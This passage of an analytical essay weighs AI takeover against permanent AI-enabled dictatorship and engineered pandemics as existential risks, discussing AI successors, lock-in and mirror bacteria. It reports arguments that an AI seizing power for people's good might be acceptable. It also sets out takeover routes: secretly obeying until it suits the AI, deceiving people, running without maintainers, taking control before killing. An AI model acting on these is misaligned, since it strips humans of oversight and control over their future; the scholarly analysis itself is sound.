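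Even conscious AI systems might be nothing like people. Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett, suggested that they might have only brief flashes of experience that end with each task, that a whole civilisation might amount to one enormous mind, or that they might feel agony that subsided only when humans praised them. Richardson also thought such minds were unlikely to build a civilisation. That claim is hard to reconcile with a takeover, because systems that can defeat humanity can presumably also plan and build. But the other possibilities still show that conscious AI systems would not necessarily be happy.

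The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have suggested that successors without consciousness could still be worth having. They do not want AI to replace humanity, but they propose preparing artificial successors in case runaway climate change or an extremely lethal pandemic wipes humans out. If the plan worked and the successors were valuable, much of humanity's potential would survive even a pandemic that killed everyone. There would then be the same reasons to doubt that the pandemic was an existential catastrophe as there are for a takeover by valuable AI.

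In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on their proposal, the philosopher Erler accepts that it is coherent. Philosophers often say that a person survives as long as a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires connects the earlier self to the later one. If software could have all of these without feeling anything, people might survive as unconscious machines. Such a life might even be good for them, if knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are valuable even when no one experiences them.

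But Erler doubts that such a life would be worth much. Few people would choose extra years in which they behaved like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything they did, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would consciously read. Erler also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer. It is hard to see what would be good about such a world. Erler concludes that the case for artificial successors is much stronger if they are conscious.

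Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. Erler thinks this unlikely. In the standard scenarios, developers design the system as a tool rather than as a being with value of its own, and it pursues some goal in a way they never intended. Successors prepared in advance would not be a reliable safeguard against such a system either, because it could have its own use for their computers. Friendly AI strong enough to protect them should also be strong enough to prevent human extinction.

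### What the AI would want

Even an AI that could feel pleasure might not produce much of it. Paul Christiano distinguishes between an AI whose welfare we should care about and an AI whose choices we should be happy with. Optimists about AI successors tend to think of them as children who will grow up to make their own strange art, but Christiano says it is just as realistic to think of them as corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be good, even if we had duties not to mistreat the AI.

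Nate Soares, who expects a takeover to kill everyone, is not attached to humans in particular either. He says he would count a future of weird artificial or alien minds having their own sort of fun as "a win", in a passage quoted in the discussion of Grilo's (2023) *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?* But he expects something bleak and desolate instead. So Soares and Barnett disagree largely about what AI systems would do, and only partly about whose lives matter.

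Grilo, who is sympathetic to AI successors, suggests that a universe full of paperclips could plausibly be good if the AI enjoyed making them. One reader called this "a niche and extreme flavor of utilitarianism". The value of such a universe would also depend on how much enjoyment it contained. A single mind running all the factories would need to feel enormous pleasure to match 10²³ good lives, while a civilisation of many conscious paperclip-makers might come closer.

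The same reader defended human values as "a decent bet" compared with a random draw from all the values an AI could have. One argument for this is that human values are complicated, and getting even a small part of them wrong could ruin the result, just as dialling one wrong digit of a friend's phone number does not reach someone similar to the friend. Another reader attributed concern for strangers to a long and particular history. Natural selection first favoured care for relatives, then for partners who returned favours, and then, once people could gossip, for anyone whose good opinion might matter. Some people then extended that care to everybody, which an AI with a different history might never do.

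One of Barnett's critics gave a numerical version. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. If an AI aligned with humanity gives those thousand equal weight, your values get a thousandth of the total. If an unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, yours get a millionth on average. From your point of view, aligned AI is therefore a thousand times better.

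The weakness of this model is that it treats the AI's values as a random draw. Developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, and both Grilo and Barnett expect this to give it values that somewhat resemble ours. Barnett adds that the values of future humans are also uncertain, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 or 1,000 years ago. Most people today have no strong wish to fill the universe with happy beings, so an AI that picked up human moral concepts might want this as much as humans do, or more.

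Ryan Greenblatt replies that almost all the value in the future will probably come from those who deliberately try to create it, so we should not look at what most people want. He thinks a computer designed to run the best possible lives could produce far more value than one that does economic work and happens to be conscious. Even if people who had thought hard about what is good held only a tenth of humanity's resources, and everyone else competed for status, that tenth could still do most of the good. He expects such people to end up agreeing with one another more than with an AI that seized power. Barnett sees no reason to treat happiness as less valuable when somebody produces it for themselves, and asks why AI systems would be less likely than humans to reflect on what is good.

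The takeover itself is a further reason for pessimism. A reader of Grilo argued that a sufficiently nice superintelligence would understand that people do not want to lose power over their lives. An AI that took this power anyway, without needing to, would probably not be very nice. So even if many possible AI systems would make good successors, the ones that seize control by force are likely to be worse than average, which counts against using the average AI to predict what would follow a takeover. This argument is not conclusive, because an AI might disempower humans for what it considered their own good, or to stop a worse AI.

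### Christiano's case for waiting

Christiano thinks an unaligned AI could be a good successor. Under a test he proposed in 2018, an AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 points and a future with aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to produce a future worth more than 90. A takeover by such an AI would lose less than 10 of those 100 points and would not be an existential catastrophe under any threshold Greaves considers.

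Christiano's main example is deliberately far-fetched. Humans could simulate the evolution of life on a planet like Earth, wait for a civilisation to appear, and hand the real world over to it. We might hesitate to treat its members worse than ourselves, since they would have evolved much as we did. If every civilisation that couldn't solve the alignment problem did this, they would in effect be swapping planets, which seems much better than each of them risking extinction. To stop selfish civilisations from taking advantage, the simulators could first test whether the simulated people would do the same for others. He calls the argument completely insane and the method hopelessly impractical, but the example suggests that a mind can have good values without anyone having aligned it with ours.

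Even so, he thinks we should strongly prefer aligned AI to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, because an aligned AI keeps humanity's options open. People could spend centuries thinking about what kind of beings should inherit the universe and still hand it over at the end. If they hand it over now and turn out to be wrong, they probably can't take it back. Grilo asks why an unaligned AI would have fewer options than an aligned one, since it could reflect and change its mind too. The reply was that an AI with randomly chosen values might well make irreversible decisions early on.

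Christiano's argument is about what to choose, so it doesn't directly measure how much value a takeover would destroy. He did guess that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought could move this to 0% or to over 90%. In a later online debate, a participant who saw no reason to give special weight to the human species estimated that a future under unaligned AI would be worth 15% as much as one under aligned AI, if both were built straight away. An opponent estimated 10–30% if AI had taken over, and 50–90% if aliens had. They had argued at length before noticing how similar their estimates for AI were.

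If we treat these estimates as values on the same scale, they all lie between 10 and 30. A takeover would then remove 70 to 90 points, which counts as an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not under the 90% threshold, which requires a loss of more than 90. The estimates are rough guesses by a few people who had already thought a lot about AI, and the 15% partly reflects its author's attachment to present people and communities. But they suggest that the choice of α can matter more than the disagreement between people who are sympathetic to AI successors and those who aren't.

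### Who would call it bad, and why

Barnett assumes that the main loss from extinction is the future that never happens, but not everyone agrees. Émile Torres's 2025 classification of views on extinction separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct.

On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct involves suffering or early death, so killing the last person on Earth is no worse than killing anyone else. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is bad as well, because of everything that can no longer exist or happen. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% and 100% of humanity is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. *Pro-extinctionists* think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them still think it would be wrong to kill people to bring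 this about.

Torres applies these views to an AI that kills everyone and to one that persuades everyone to stop having children. The table extends the comparison to successors and pandemics.

| View | AI kills everyone, then flourishes | A pandemic kills everyone | AI persuades everyone not to have children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the deaths and suffering | Very bad, for the same reason | Not bad, if people choose freely |
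| Further-loss | Very bad for the victims; the further loss depends on what the AI preserves | Very bad, mainly because of the lost future | Very bad, unless the AI is a worthy successor |
| Pro-extinctionist (most) | Very bad while people are dying; what follows may be better or worse | Very bad while people are dying, but better afterwards | An improvement |

Torres is sceptical that superintelligence is likely to destroy humanity, and mostly accepts an equivalence view. On this view, a valuable successor does nothing to excuse a takeover, because it does not bring back the dead or undo their suffering. A takeover and a pandemic that kill the same people equally painfully are equally bad. Torres adds that people who knew humanity was ending might suffer more than the victims of other disasters, because they could not take comfort in knowing that others would carry on. Knowing that machines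 would carry on might comfort some of them, but probably not many.

People who hold further-loss views differ in what they think would be lost. An AI civilisation could complete a scientific theory of the universe and contain enormous numbers of happy beings. It could keep the paintings in the museums, although there might be nobody left who was moved by them. But people would find it a poor substitute if they value human friendship, family celebrations and jokes, or hope that later generations will remember those who came before them. So a person can believe that extinction is bad mostly because of the lost future and still not accept AI as a replacement, without thinking that human DNA is special.

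A pro-extinctionist's answer depends on why they want humanity gone. Someone who objects to the damage humans do to nature would not welcome machines that covered the planet with power plants. Someone who thinks life contains too much suffering would object to AI successors that could suffer too.

### When suffering counts for more

Many people give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, but still don't want humanity to die out. If they give suffering much more weight, the future may look less valuable or even bad on balance, and Greaves notes that such views are less likely to imply that premature extinction is bad. A painless extinction might then not be a catastrophe. A pandemic that killed everyone would still be terrible because of the pain and grief it caused, but the empty future that followed would not make it worse.

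AI could cause a future much worse than an empty one. Pain evolved because it helps animals learn and avoid harm, and a superintelligence might build vast numbers of worker programs that feel pain for the same reason. If it did not care about suffering, it would have no reason to look for a less painful design. This is speculative, since nobody knows which programs, if any, can suffer. But no pathogen could do anything comparable, so AI may rank first by a wider margin on a suffering-focused view than on other views. On that view, a takeover that keeps people alive may also be worse than one that kills them. The margin also depends on what humans would do if they stayed in charge, because they might create suffering minds too.

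Greaves's formula does not work on such a view, because it measures badness against extinction. Suppose the future has an expected value of −20, so extinction, at 0, would be an improvement. An event then slightly reduces future suffering, raising the expected value to −15. The left side of the formula is −20 − (−15) = −5. With α at 50%, the right side is 0.5 × (−20 − 0) = −10. Since −5 is greater than −10, the event counts as an existential catastrophe even though it made things better. Greaves says people who hold such views will probably need a different benchmark, but she expects them still to find the concept useful, for example to describe a permanent totalitarian regime.

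### Successors that people choose

By the mid-1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had both suggested that it could be good for machines to replace humans. By 2026 this idea, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch named "successionism", had a small but apparently growing following in Silicon Valley. One of its most active advocates, Daniel Faggella, calls for a "worthy successor" to humanity and regards permanent human rule as a fantasy. He argues that human happiness and love are small compared with what other minds could one day achieve.

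Advocates may be claiming that AI should make the important decisions about the future, that a world in which only AI systems had experiences could be as good as ours or better, or both. Someone who wants a wise AI to govern a world full of humans might accept the first claim and reject the second. Others might accept the second but still want humans to decide when, if ever, to hand over control.

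Critics complain that successionists pick an abstract quality, such as complexity or intelligence, and want to maximize it. One critic compares this to replacing a forest with plastic trees that are greener than real ones. Random noise is the most complex thing possible under one standard mathematical definition, but nobody wants to fill the universe with it. A defender replies that plastic trees are obviously worse, and that a better forest would have giant trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The defender also imagines that people might one day know an AI so kind and intelligent that they would choose it as their descendant instead of having children, and they could want this without an abstract theory of value.

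A succession of this kind would differ from a misaligned takeover in almost every respect that matters to the potential-based definition. People would have time to study their successors and find out whether they were conscious, and could refuse the succession if they didn't like what they found. In a misaligned takeover, nobody has chosen the AI for its good values. A persuasive case for deliberate succession is therefore only weak evidence that a takeover would turn out well. It matters to the ranking mainly because it shows that a future without humans is not automatically worthless.

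Deliberate succession can still go badly wrong if only a few people choose it. If the leaders of one company handed the world to an AI they considered worthy, the AI would be doing what its developers intended, so this would not be an AI takeover. But everyone else would still have lost control of their future. And if the leaders were mistaken about what the AI felt or cared about, the future could hold as little of value as it would after a misaligned takeover.

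## If lost potential counts: permanent dictatorship built with AI

Humanity can lose most of its potential even if humans survive and a few of them remain in charge. If a dictator used obedient AI to rule the world forever, that would not be an existential catastrophe under an extinction-only definition, however miserable everyone else was.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) write that human extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for existential catastrophe. It isn't sufficient if valuable successors carry on. Their examples of catastrophe without extinction include a misaligned superintelligence that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as humans have done with giant pandas; a stable totalitarian regime that the world never escapes; and evolutionary pressures that wear away everything of value. The first is an AI takeover, but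 the totalitarian regime need not be, and it could change AI takeover's place in the ranking.

### How a regime could last forever

Totalitarian regimes have been short-lived so far. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in Econlib (2005) that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. He asks whether this was inevitable or a lucky accident.

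Caplan's answer depends on succession. A regime survives only if its next leaders believe in it too. But while free countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad makes them lose faith. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a world regime would have no rivals to keep up with. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which draws on Caplan's work, also considers surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer-lived leaders.

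AI could keep a dictator's rules in force after the dictator dies, without a successor. MacAskill and Assadi cite an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that an artificial general intelligence told to enforce a constitution could do so indefinitely. The system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload an original version to check that its goals had not changed.

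AI could also make it easier to seize power. Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems trained to obey one person would not refuse, and they could read everybody's messages. A small group inside a leading AI company or government might secretly make its systems loyal to itself, use them to take over the country that has the strongest AI, and then conquer other countries.

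The group's regime could start out temporary and become permanent later. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator is secure for only ten years but uses them to find ways of holding power for another twenty. If somebody develops artificial general intelligence in those twenty years, the dictator can use it to stay in power forever. Space settlement could also make a group's control permanent. Stars are so far apart that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, so whoever settled it first could keep it.

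It is easier to believe that AI would help dictators than that it would help them forever. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its own series on AI and the future, and calls the series' main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since argued the case in more detail, but lock-in could still fail. An AI with fixed goals would keep learning, and new knowledge might change how it interprets its instructions. A constitution that protects "citizens" might eventually protect beings that its drafters never imagined.

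Very small chances of escape matter over such long periods. Suppose the future lasts a billion years, its value is spread evenly over time, and the years under the regime are worth nothing. With a one-in-a-million chance of overthrow each year, the regime would last a million years on average, and humanity would lose only 0.1% of its future. The expected loss would exceed half only if the yearly chance of overthrow were below about 1 in 630 million. No human institution has been nearly that stable, so the argument for permanence relies heavily on exact copying and error-checking.

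Some people think that even a world dictatorship would eventually stop mattering, and that only the end of civilisation has permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi reject this view, but point out that anyone who accepts it should try to ensure the survival of human-originating civilisation, which an AI that killed every human would carry on. On this view, a pandemic that killed everyone would count as an existential catastrophe, but an AI takeover would not, even if the AI built nothing of value.

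### When the catastrophe happens

In a case Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. At first, only the dictatorship's inner circle knows that powerful AI has already made this impossible, but one day everyone else finds out.

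A simple expected-value test may count the discovery that the regime is permanent as the existential catastrophe, rather than the takeover. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery was only how people learned of it. Suppose humanity's prospects were worth 100 before the takeover, a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, and overthrowing the regime would restore everything. If people think there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent, their prospects after the takeover are worth 80. The discovery lowers them from 80 to 0, so it counts at any threshold, while the takeover lowered them by only 20 and does not count.

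Greaves avoids this by asking what an event causes. Finding out about the regime doesn't make it any stronger, so the discovery destroys nothing. But the size of the loss from the takeover itself still depends on how we describe it. The loss may be just 20, on the evidence people had, if we describe the event only as "a dictatorship takes over", but it is 100 if we describe it as "a dictatorship that AI has made permanent takes over".

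Another option is to use the objective chance of recovery, whether or not anyone could know it. That chance collapses when the regime becomes permanent, which is when we would intuitively date the catastrophe. Greaves slightly prefers to use evidence, because it is unclear which science should supply the objective chances. But using evidence creates another problem if everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship for thirteen years. Their expectations already include it, so assuming that it happened doesn't change them. One solution is to say that it *was* an existential catastrophe, judged by the evidence available before it happened.

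An AI takeover could be secret too. AI systems might control every army and power grid but keep following instructions until it suited them to stop. By Greaves's reasoning, the catastrophe would already have happened, even though people still held elections and passed laws.

A catastrophe that comes in stages is harder to date. Suppose MacAskill and Assadi's dictator reduces humanity's prospects from 100 to 60 by seizing power, from 60 to 33 by finding a way to hold on for twenty more years, and from 33 to 0 by acquiring artificial general intelligence. The first two steps remove 40% and 45% of what was left, so only the last step meets Greaves's 50% threshold, even though the first two together remove two-thirds of humanity's original prospects. We can avoid this problem by treating the dictator's whole rise to power as one event.

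### Which of the two is more likely

Human-led lock-in is not an AI takeover, because the AI does what the people controlling it want. The two might still look the same to most people, who would see the same drones and street cameras. If a list of existential risks has a single entry for "AI", both belong in it, but a list that ranks AI takeover needs a separate entry for human-led lock-in, which could rank first.

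Suppose, for example, that Ord's 1 in 10 for AI covers only takeover and human-led lock-in. If lock-in makes up six of those ten percentage points, it ranks first, takeover second with four, and engineered pandemics third with about 3.3. If lock-in makes up seven, takeover falls to third. Pandemics can't come first under any split, because the larger part is always at least five points.

Sometimes it is unclear who has taken over. A leader who seizes power with AI has to trust it with weapons, and can't easily ask people to check its work, since many of them would oppose the coup. That makes it easier for a misaligned AI to take control later. The AI might even leave the leader in place because other governments prefer to negotiate with a human. If the AI chooses which of the leader's orders to follow, this is an AI takeover, even if the leader believes otherwise. But if an AI conquers a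 country and hands it over to the person who ordered the conquest, that is some evidence that the AI is obedient.

Cases that begin as a human coup and end as an AI takeover also make the probabilities harder to add. If there is a 6% chance of a human-led seizure of world power and a 5% chance of an AI takeover, and both figures include the same 2% chance that both happen, the chance of at least one is 9%, not 11%.

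In a chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. Spread evenly, this is about 0.5% per century, much less than Ord's estimates for AI or engineered pandemics. But Caplan's estimate is not specific to AI, and he made it long before today's AI systems existed. It also includes regimes that end after a thousand years, which would not be permanent.

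MacAskill and Assadi think that some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Their estimate covers every kind of lock-in, including a wise constitution that lasted forever and the values of an AI that had taken over, so we cannot infer from it how likely a permanent human dictatorship is.

Christiano's 2023 estimates are more useful here. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future. If every takeover ruins the future, about 24 percentage points are left for all other causes. Human-led lock-in would have to account for more than 22 of those points to rank above AI takeover, which seems unlikely because the 24 points also cover ruinous wars and other disasters. But if some takeovers turn out well, more than 24 points are left for other causes. The estimates are also too rough to decide a close comparison.

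Efforts to prevent other disasters could also contribute to permanent dictatorship. Caplan worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would become an excuse for world government, and that world government would lead to totalitarianism. If governments united to prevent engineered pandemics and the result was a permanent tyranny, it would be hard to decide whether to attribute the catastrophe to pandemics, politics or the AI that kept the tyranny in place.

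### Would a dictator be worse than a misaligned AI?

The ranking also depends on how likely each event is to ruin the future. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

Davidson observes that current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it much more closely. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human.

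But an AI or human who seized the world would not be an average one. If an AI takes over, its training has failed in some way. We also know much less about the range of values an AI might have than about the range of human values. Davidson replies that developers train AI both to accept human control and to have good values, and that they could fail at the first while partly succeeding at the second. An AI might take power because it cared about people and thought it could look after them better.

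People who would seize the world are also likely to be worse than average. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed, and some might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely for an AI. A human ruler might also make enormous mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, although a ruler who took good advice from AI could avoid them too. But many people are cruel because it gets them something, and a dictator with total security and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from cruelty.

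The argument's first step is its weakest. Davidson notes that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward them for finishing work quickly and not for kindness. In the British safety test that Christiano described, the Claude agent behaved much less nicely than chatbots do in conversation. An AI that cares mainly about finishing tasks would not torture anyone for revenge, but it might fill the universe with well-organised projects that are no use to anybody. A selfish dictator would probably at least want some things that other humans value, such as friendship, pleasure and games.

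If Davidson is right, human-led lock-in could rank above AI takeover even if it is somewhat less likely, because a larger share of dictatorships than of AI takeovers would be existential catastrophes. His comparison does not establish which event is more likely.

### If a dictatorship keeps half the value

Not every permanent dictatorship would destroy most of the future's value. One that left exactly half of the value humanity could otherwise expect would not count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's 50% threshold, which requires a loss of *more* than half. A slightly worse dictatorship would count, but it would still be far from the 90% threshold.

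This would hardly matter if such halfway futures were very unlikely. On the view that MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*, almost every future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can lead to anything in between. Bostrom has suggested something similar to support *Maxipok*, his rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

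MacAskill and Assadi's counterexample to Dichotomy is an immortal dictator. The future could be wonderful, terrible or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wants. The dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind. So a civilisation could survive for a very long time without discovering what is good and doing it, contrary to what defenders of Dichotomy might hope. Even a dictator who had satisfied every selfish wish and devoted the remaining galaxies to moral goals might fill them with temples to a favourite god.

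Another argument for Dichotomy is that the best possible use of resources may be more than a thousand times as valuable as almost any other likely use. If so, a dictatorship that seemed half as good as possible would be close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they warn against inferring it from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangements of matter are working cars.

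This argument would also make free societies look worse. If a free humanity had a 10% chance of finding and choosing the best use of resources, and every other use were worth almost nothing, its prospects would be worth only 10 out of 100. A dictator with a 6% chance of doing the same would reduce that to 6, a 40% loss, which is too small to count under either threshold.

There may instead be an upper limit on how good the future can be. Suppose a dictator lets a hundred billion people live happily in the solar system but forbids anyone to leave it. If value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives, the ban is an existential catastrophe, because it gives up nearly all of the roughly 10²² star systems humanity could reach. But if a future with a hundred billion happy people is already close to the limit, humanity has lost almost nothing.

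The same would be true of a misaligned AI that left the solar system to happy humans and wasted everything else, at least if being powerless didn't make their lives much less valuable. AI takeover would then lose some of its lead over a pandemic that killed everyone, because the pandemic would count either way.

MacAskill and Assadi object that badness does not seem to have a similar limit, since torturing ten times as many people seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's survival undesirable on average, which few people who worry about extinction would accept.

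They also give two more general arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may divide up space, and some may use their share well while others waste it. If a dictator controlled half of the galaxies and a good society controlled the rest, about half of the value would remain. The second is that nobody knows which theory of value is right, so we should spread our expectations over many theories, and the result will usually include some futures of middling value. One reader thought the first argument might work the other way. If thousands of groups divided up space, their successes and failures would average out, and most futures would be about equally good.

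Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, begins with an example of a lock-in that is harmful but not an existential catastrophe. Terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction is 1%. A strong world government would cut this to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control that makes every future period 5% worse. MacAskill and Assadi's formula for the overall effect is

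(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀),

where *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the value of the future if we avoid it, and 0 and 1 stand for the world without and with the new government. If *K*₀ is 100, the first part is a gain of 1 and the second is a loss of 5. The government makes the future worse by 4 points on average, although it reduces existential risk. It would be worth having only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

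One reader of the paper replied that Maxipok doesn't need anything as strong as Dichotomy. It is enough if *most* of the things that could be locked in, and would predictably make the future worse, would leave less than 10% of its value, since they would then be existential catastrophes themselves. As a possible reason for so little value, another reader suggested that it may be very hard to get far above zero without a long and careful process for deciding what to do with the future. A dictator would probably skip that process.

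This reply seems more convincing for dictatorships than for lock-in in general. A treaty that divided space slightly unfairly might waste a few percent of the future, but one person who controlled everything and refused to listen to criticism could easily waste nearly all of it. But nobody has measured how often this would happen, and the reply relies on intuitions about value that MacAskill and Assadi do not fully share.

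Whether AI takeover still ranks first could depend on how much of the future's value a permanent dictatorship would destroy. Suppose human-led lock-in has a 6% chance and AI takeover a 5% chance, and every takeover leaves a worthless future. If nearly all dictatorships destroy more than 90% of the value, human-led lock-in ranks first, at almost 6%. If half of them keep most of the value, only 3% counts as existential catastrophe, and AI takeover ranks first.

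## Engineered pandemics under the same tests

An AI takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe under every definition, but another hazard ranks first under a given definition only if it fits that definition better. Engineered pandemics are the obvious candidate, but they too can leave survivors, who might rebuild.

### Why the last survivors are hard to reach

A disease that infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 people alive, or about five in a town of 50,000. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, gives this example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He thinks even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

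The people who never catch the disease are a bigger obstacle. If 1% of humanity avoids infection, 80 million people survive, however lethal the pathogen is. A pandemic would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million to bring the population below 5,000, the level some forecasters treat as extinction. Infecting the remaining people also gets harder as the disease spreads, because frightened people isolate themselves and fewer travellers carry the infection.

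No known pandemic has come close to killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of extinction risks, reports that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, but millions survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could plausibly be the main cause of human extinction.

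A designed pathogen might not have the limits of natural ones, so this record is a weaker guide to engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 with a 2017 paper in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low". The two estimates are probably closer than they look, because Ord's covers more than extinction.

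Somebody would also have to want to kill everyone, or be extraordinarily careless. Williams reports that many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that states would have much use for a weapon they could not aim, although some thought a group that wanted to kill everyone might. Such groups are rare. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks, planned to spare its own several thousand members. If its plan had worked, fewer than 5,000 people might have been left, and some forecasters would have had to call this extinction even though the cult meant to carry on the species.

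### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025, Vermeer and two RAND colleagues tried to work out how AI could kill every human. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it against nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They examined only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

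They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too scattered. They did consider pathogens a plausible extinction threat. Deliberate design could probably bring lethality close to 100%, and an AI might spread the disease quickly. The main obstacle was again that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

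The full report is more cautious than Vermeer's article. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers write that they were "not able to determine" whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They were more confident that extreme heating could make the Earth uninhabitable, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

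They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of killing everyone;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover its plan;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

The last of these is especially demanding in a pandemic, because the AI would still have to deal with the isolated communities after the people who kept it running had died.

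RAND's finding is therefore weaker evidence that pandemics rival AI as a threat than it first appears. RAND found extinction plausible when a pathogen was combined with an actor that kept acting after the first outbreak. A terrorist group could in principle be that actor, but its members would have to survive their own pandemic and then search the world for the other survivors.

The report also concludes that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a by-product of an AI's other projects. The report's conclusion seems to contradict this, but it does not apply to machines that cover the planet with factories, which the researchers did not study.

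*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND's researchers looked for ways to kill everyone at once, whereas conquerors usually take control first. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 Dutch people. An AI that took control this way could later kill people by any method and over any length of time.

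This is a good answer to the problem of isolated survivors, and it has no equivalent for pathogens. However, Greenblatt's reasons for thinking a victorious AI might spare people would still apply.

### Mirror bacteria

An engineered organism called a mirror bacterium might reach isolated people without anyone's help. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life because too many molecules would have to reverse at once, and nobody has yet made one in a laboratory.

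Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that scientists should not try. The 38 authors included researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria using molecules that fit together by shape, and many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium.
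2. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked.
3. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them.
4. Mirror bacteria could find enough food in nature, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form.
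5. They might therefore spread through soil, water and animals all over the world, and cause lethal infections in "a substantial fraction" of plant and animal species, including humans.

The authors say they cannot rule out the last step, but they give no probability for it. They also think drugs, resistant crops and engineered viruses would protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across the whole planet.

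If they are right, isolation would offer much less protection than in an ordinary pandemic. People on a remote island could avoid every infected person and still be exposed to the bacteria in the soil, or lose their crops to them. A laboratory accident could be enough, without anyone intending harm or hunting for survivors. But a substantial fraction of species is not all of them, and some people might survive in sealed shelters or be resistant.

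Later assessments agree more about what to do than about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, expected them to be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and to survive poorly. He also took part in a two-day workshop in September 2025, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Participants disagreed about how immune systems would respond and whether mirror organisms could live in nature at all. They also highlighted that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking.

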